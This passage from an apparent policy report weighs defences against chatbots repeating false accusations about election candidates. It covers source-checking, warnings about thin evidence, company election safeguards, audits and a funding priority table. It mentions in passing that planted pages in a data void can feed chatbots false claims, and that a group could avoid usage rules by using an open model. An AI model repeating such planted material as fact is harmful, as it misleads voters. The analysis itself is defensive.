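A chatbot's developer can apply a defence to every answer at once, without needing raters to agree. After the false answers about Talarico, the Council on Foreign Relations argued that chatbots should tell users when information on a subject is scarce or poorly sourced, as many search engines do. The chatbots that Guerra and colleagues tested used most of the planted material without a warning. It isn't known whether such a warning would change what users believe. Orchinik and Rand's warning worked, which is encouraging, but it was about a chatbot's motives rather than its sources.

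Developers could also set a higher standard for damaging claims that are only hours old. A chatbot might refuse to state an accusation against a named person as fact until two outlets had independently confirmed it, though this would favour established outlets and delay a true story that a small local site broke alone. A simpler rule would be to check that each cited page contains the claim. The pages AI Overview cited for its Talarico answer did not contain it. This check would require some extra computing but have hardly any other drawbacks.

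The companies' safeguards for the 2026 midterms mostly dealt with voting information and AI-made media rather than false accusations against candidates. In *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), a Google vice-president, promised official information on polling places and registration deadlines, live results from the Associated Press, invisible watermarks on AI-made media and stricter limits on misleading election images. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists similar data partnerships. These measures should help with questions that have an official answer, but no election office publishes a list of false accusations against candidates, and a watermark can't expose a fake made with a tool that doesn't add one. Microsoft also announced safeguards in September, about a month before the Talarico failures, and acknowledged that election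 information changes quickly and can lack context.

Having models search the web more often isn't enough either. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* reports that two Claude models searched in 92 and 95 per cent of tests with questions about the midterms. Searching keeps answers up to date, but during a data void the newest page may have been planted.

OpenAI also bans political adverts in ChatGPT and forbids customers to use its products for mass campaign messages about a candidate, party or ballot measure. The campaign-message rule might not cover the group's 50,000 posts, because the driving charge is being decided by a council vote rather than a ballot measure. A separate ban on deceiving people about the origin of AI-generated content would probably cover them if the group posted from invented accounts. The group could avoid both rules by using an open model.

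Outside audits can reveal failures that companies miss or don't publish. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an audit that collected 151,872 answers and nearly 1.6 million citations from seven AI products. The audit found large differences in accuracy between products and significant gaps between answers in English and Spanish. States United's *AI and Elections* found that accuracy had improved, but nobody has shown that audits caused the improvement. Audits would be more relevant to persuasion if auditors asked about rumours within hours of their appearance, when chatbots are weakest, as NewsGuard did in the Talarico case.

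### What to fund first

For a city or small foundation that can afford only a few of these measures, the comparison of routes suggests starting with relayers, because one mention by the radio host could change the minds of 60 to 1,500 people. If a phone call cut the chance that he would use the chart from 20 to 10 per cent, it would prevent between 6 and 150 changed minds on average. A compulsory notice on the group's chatbot would prevent about 13 to 38. The 10-point cut is a guess, so the main reason to put the phone call first is that it costs so little.

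| Order | Measure | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish reliable figures early, and alert the journalists and politicians most likely to repeat a false claim | Inference, with a related trial on reporters |
| 2 | Remind politicians that fact-checkers are watching | One field trial, with few cases |
| 3 | Require campaign chatbots to disclose their purpose, and warn users in general terms | Three randomised experiments with recruited participants |
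| 4 | Press developers to check sources and flag thin evidence on new claims | Inference from audits and known failures |
| 5 | Press platforms to act on covert networks and repeat impostors | Observational studies of account removal |

The first measure also helps with chatbots, because the figures that persuade a reporter to drop the chart can fill the information gap that a planted page would exploit. The third measure has the best evidence and would rank first if AI assistants began starting political conversations with many people. A national regulator might rank the fourth higher than a city would, since a change by one developer could reach millions of users and a city has little influence over Google.

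Labels that only identify AI may be worth having for honesty's sake, but both trials suggest that a budget for reducing persuasion should be spent on other defences.
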